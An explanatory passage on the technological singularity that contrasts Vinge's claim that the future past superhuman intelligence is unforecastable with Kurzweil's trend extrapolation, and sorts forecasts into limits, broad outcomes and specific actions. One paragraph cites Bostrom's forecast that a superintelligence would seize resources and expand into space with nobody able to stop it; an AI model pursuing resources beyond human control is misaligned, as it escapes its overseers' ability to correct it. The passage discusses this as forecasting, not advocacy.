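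That contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, because it predicts what superhuman minds will achieve. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim that progress would speed up enormously once minds worked at the speed of transistors.

A forecaster can, without contradiction, extend a trend up to the threshold and stop there, roughly as Vinge did with computer hardware in 1993. But the smoothness of the earlier curve could not justify abandoning the trend at that point, so he needed another reason, which was superhuman intelligence.

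According to LessWrong, an online forum, Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045, and his school projects trends in computing, gene sequencing and brain scanning into the future. His position is consistent, as Vinge's is, because he accepts that we can say something about what lies beyond the Singularity. But people contradict themselves if they extend Kurzweil's smooth curves past 2045 while also accepting Vinge's view that the future past the Singularity cannot be forecast.

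The two claims are compatible if both are weakened. A forecaster could expect computing power to keep growing after superhuman minds arrive but have little idea what those minds will use it for. The future would then be partly predictable, and forecasters could usefully try to work out which parts.

### What may remain forecastable

Forecasts about a world with smarter minds differ greatly in how much they require the forecaster to know about those minds.

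| Kind of forecast | Example | What the forecaster has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | No signal from Earth reaches the nearest star in under 4.2 years | Physics or mathematics |
| Broad outcome | A strong chess program beats a novice | The goal, the program's strength and the opposition |
| Specific action | The program's twentieth move | How it chooses, or what restricts its choice |

Limits are the safest basis for forecasts, because they hold for every mind. A child who has learned to play noughts and crosses properly will never lose, however intelligent the opponent, because perfect play always gives at least a draw. This is a mathematical fact and cannot change. Physical limits are slightly less certain. Vinge warned in his reply to Benford that some barriers we regard as fixed may be misconceptions. Limits also rule out only some futures, and they can't be used to predict which of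 the many others will happen.

Forecasts of broad outcomes depend mainly on how well we know a superintelligence's goals. Competition could partly make up for not knowing them. Bostrom suggested that if many independent superhuman agents competed, we could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour, because agents that wasted resources would tend to lose out. But he suspected that there might not be several competing agents. He also predicted that a superintelligence would expand into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. That forecast is riskier, since it assumes that the agent wants more resources and meets nobody able to stop it.

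Specific actions are the hardest to predict, and Vinge's first premise is often right about them. It fails when something narrows the choice. If Deep Blue is in check and has only one legal move, a novice can predict that move with certainty.

A capable agent may also choose to be predictable. A passenger who couldn't design any part of a 747 can look up where it should be at noon tomorrow. The timetable is usually roughly right because the airline wants passengers to rely on it and would lose them if it were often wrong. A superhuman mind could announce its plans too, but people would need a reason to believe it.
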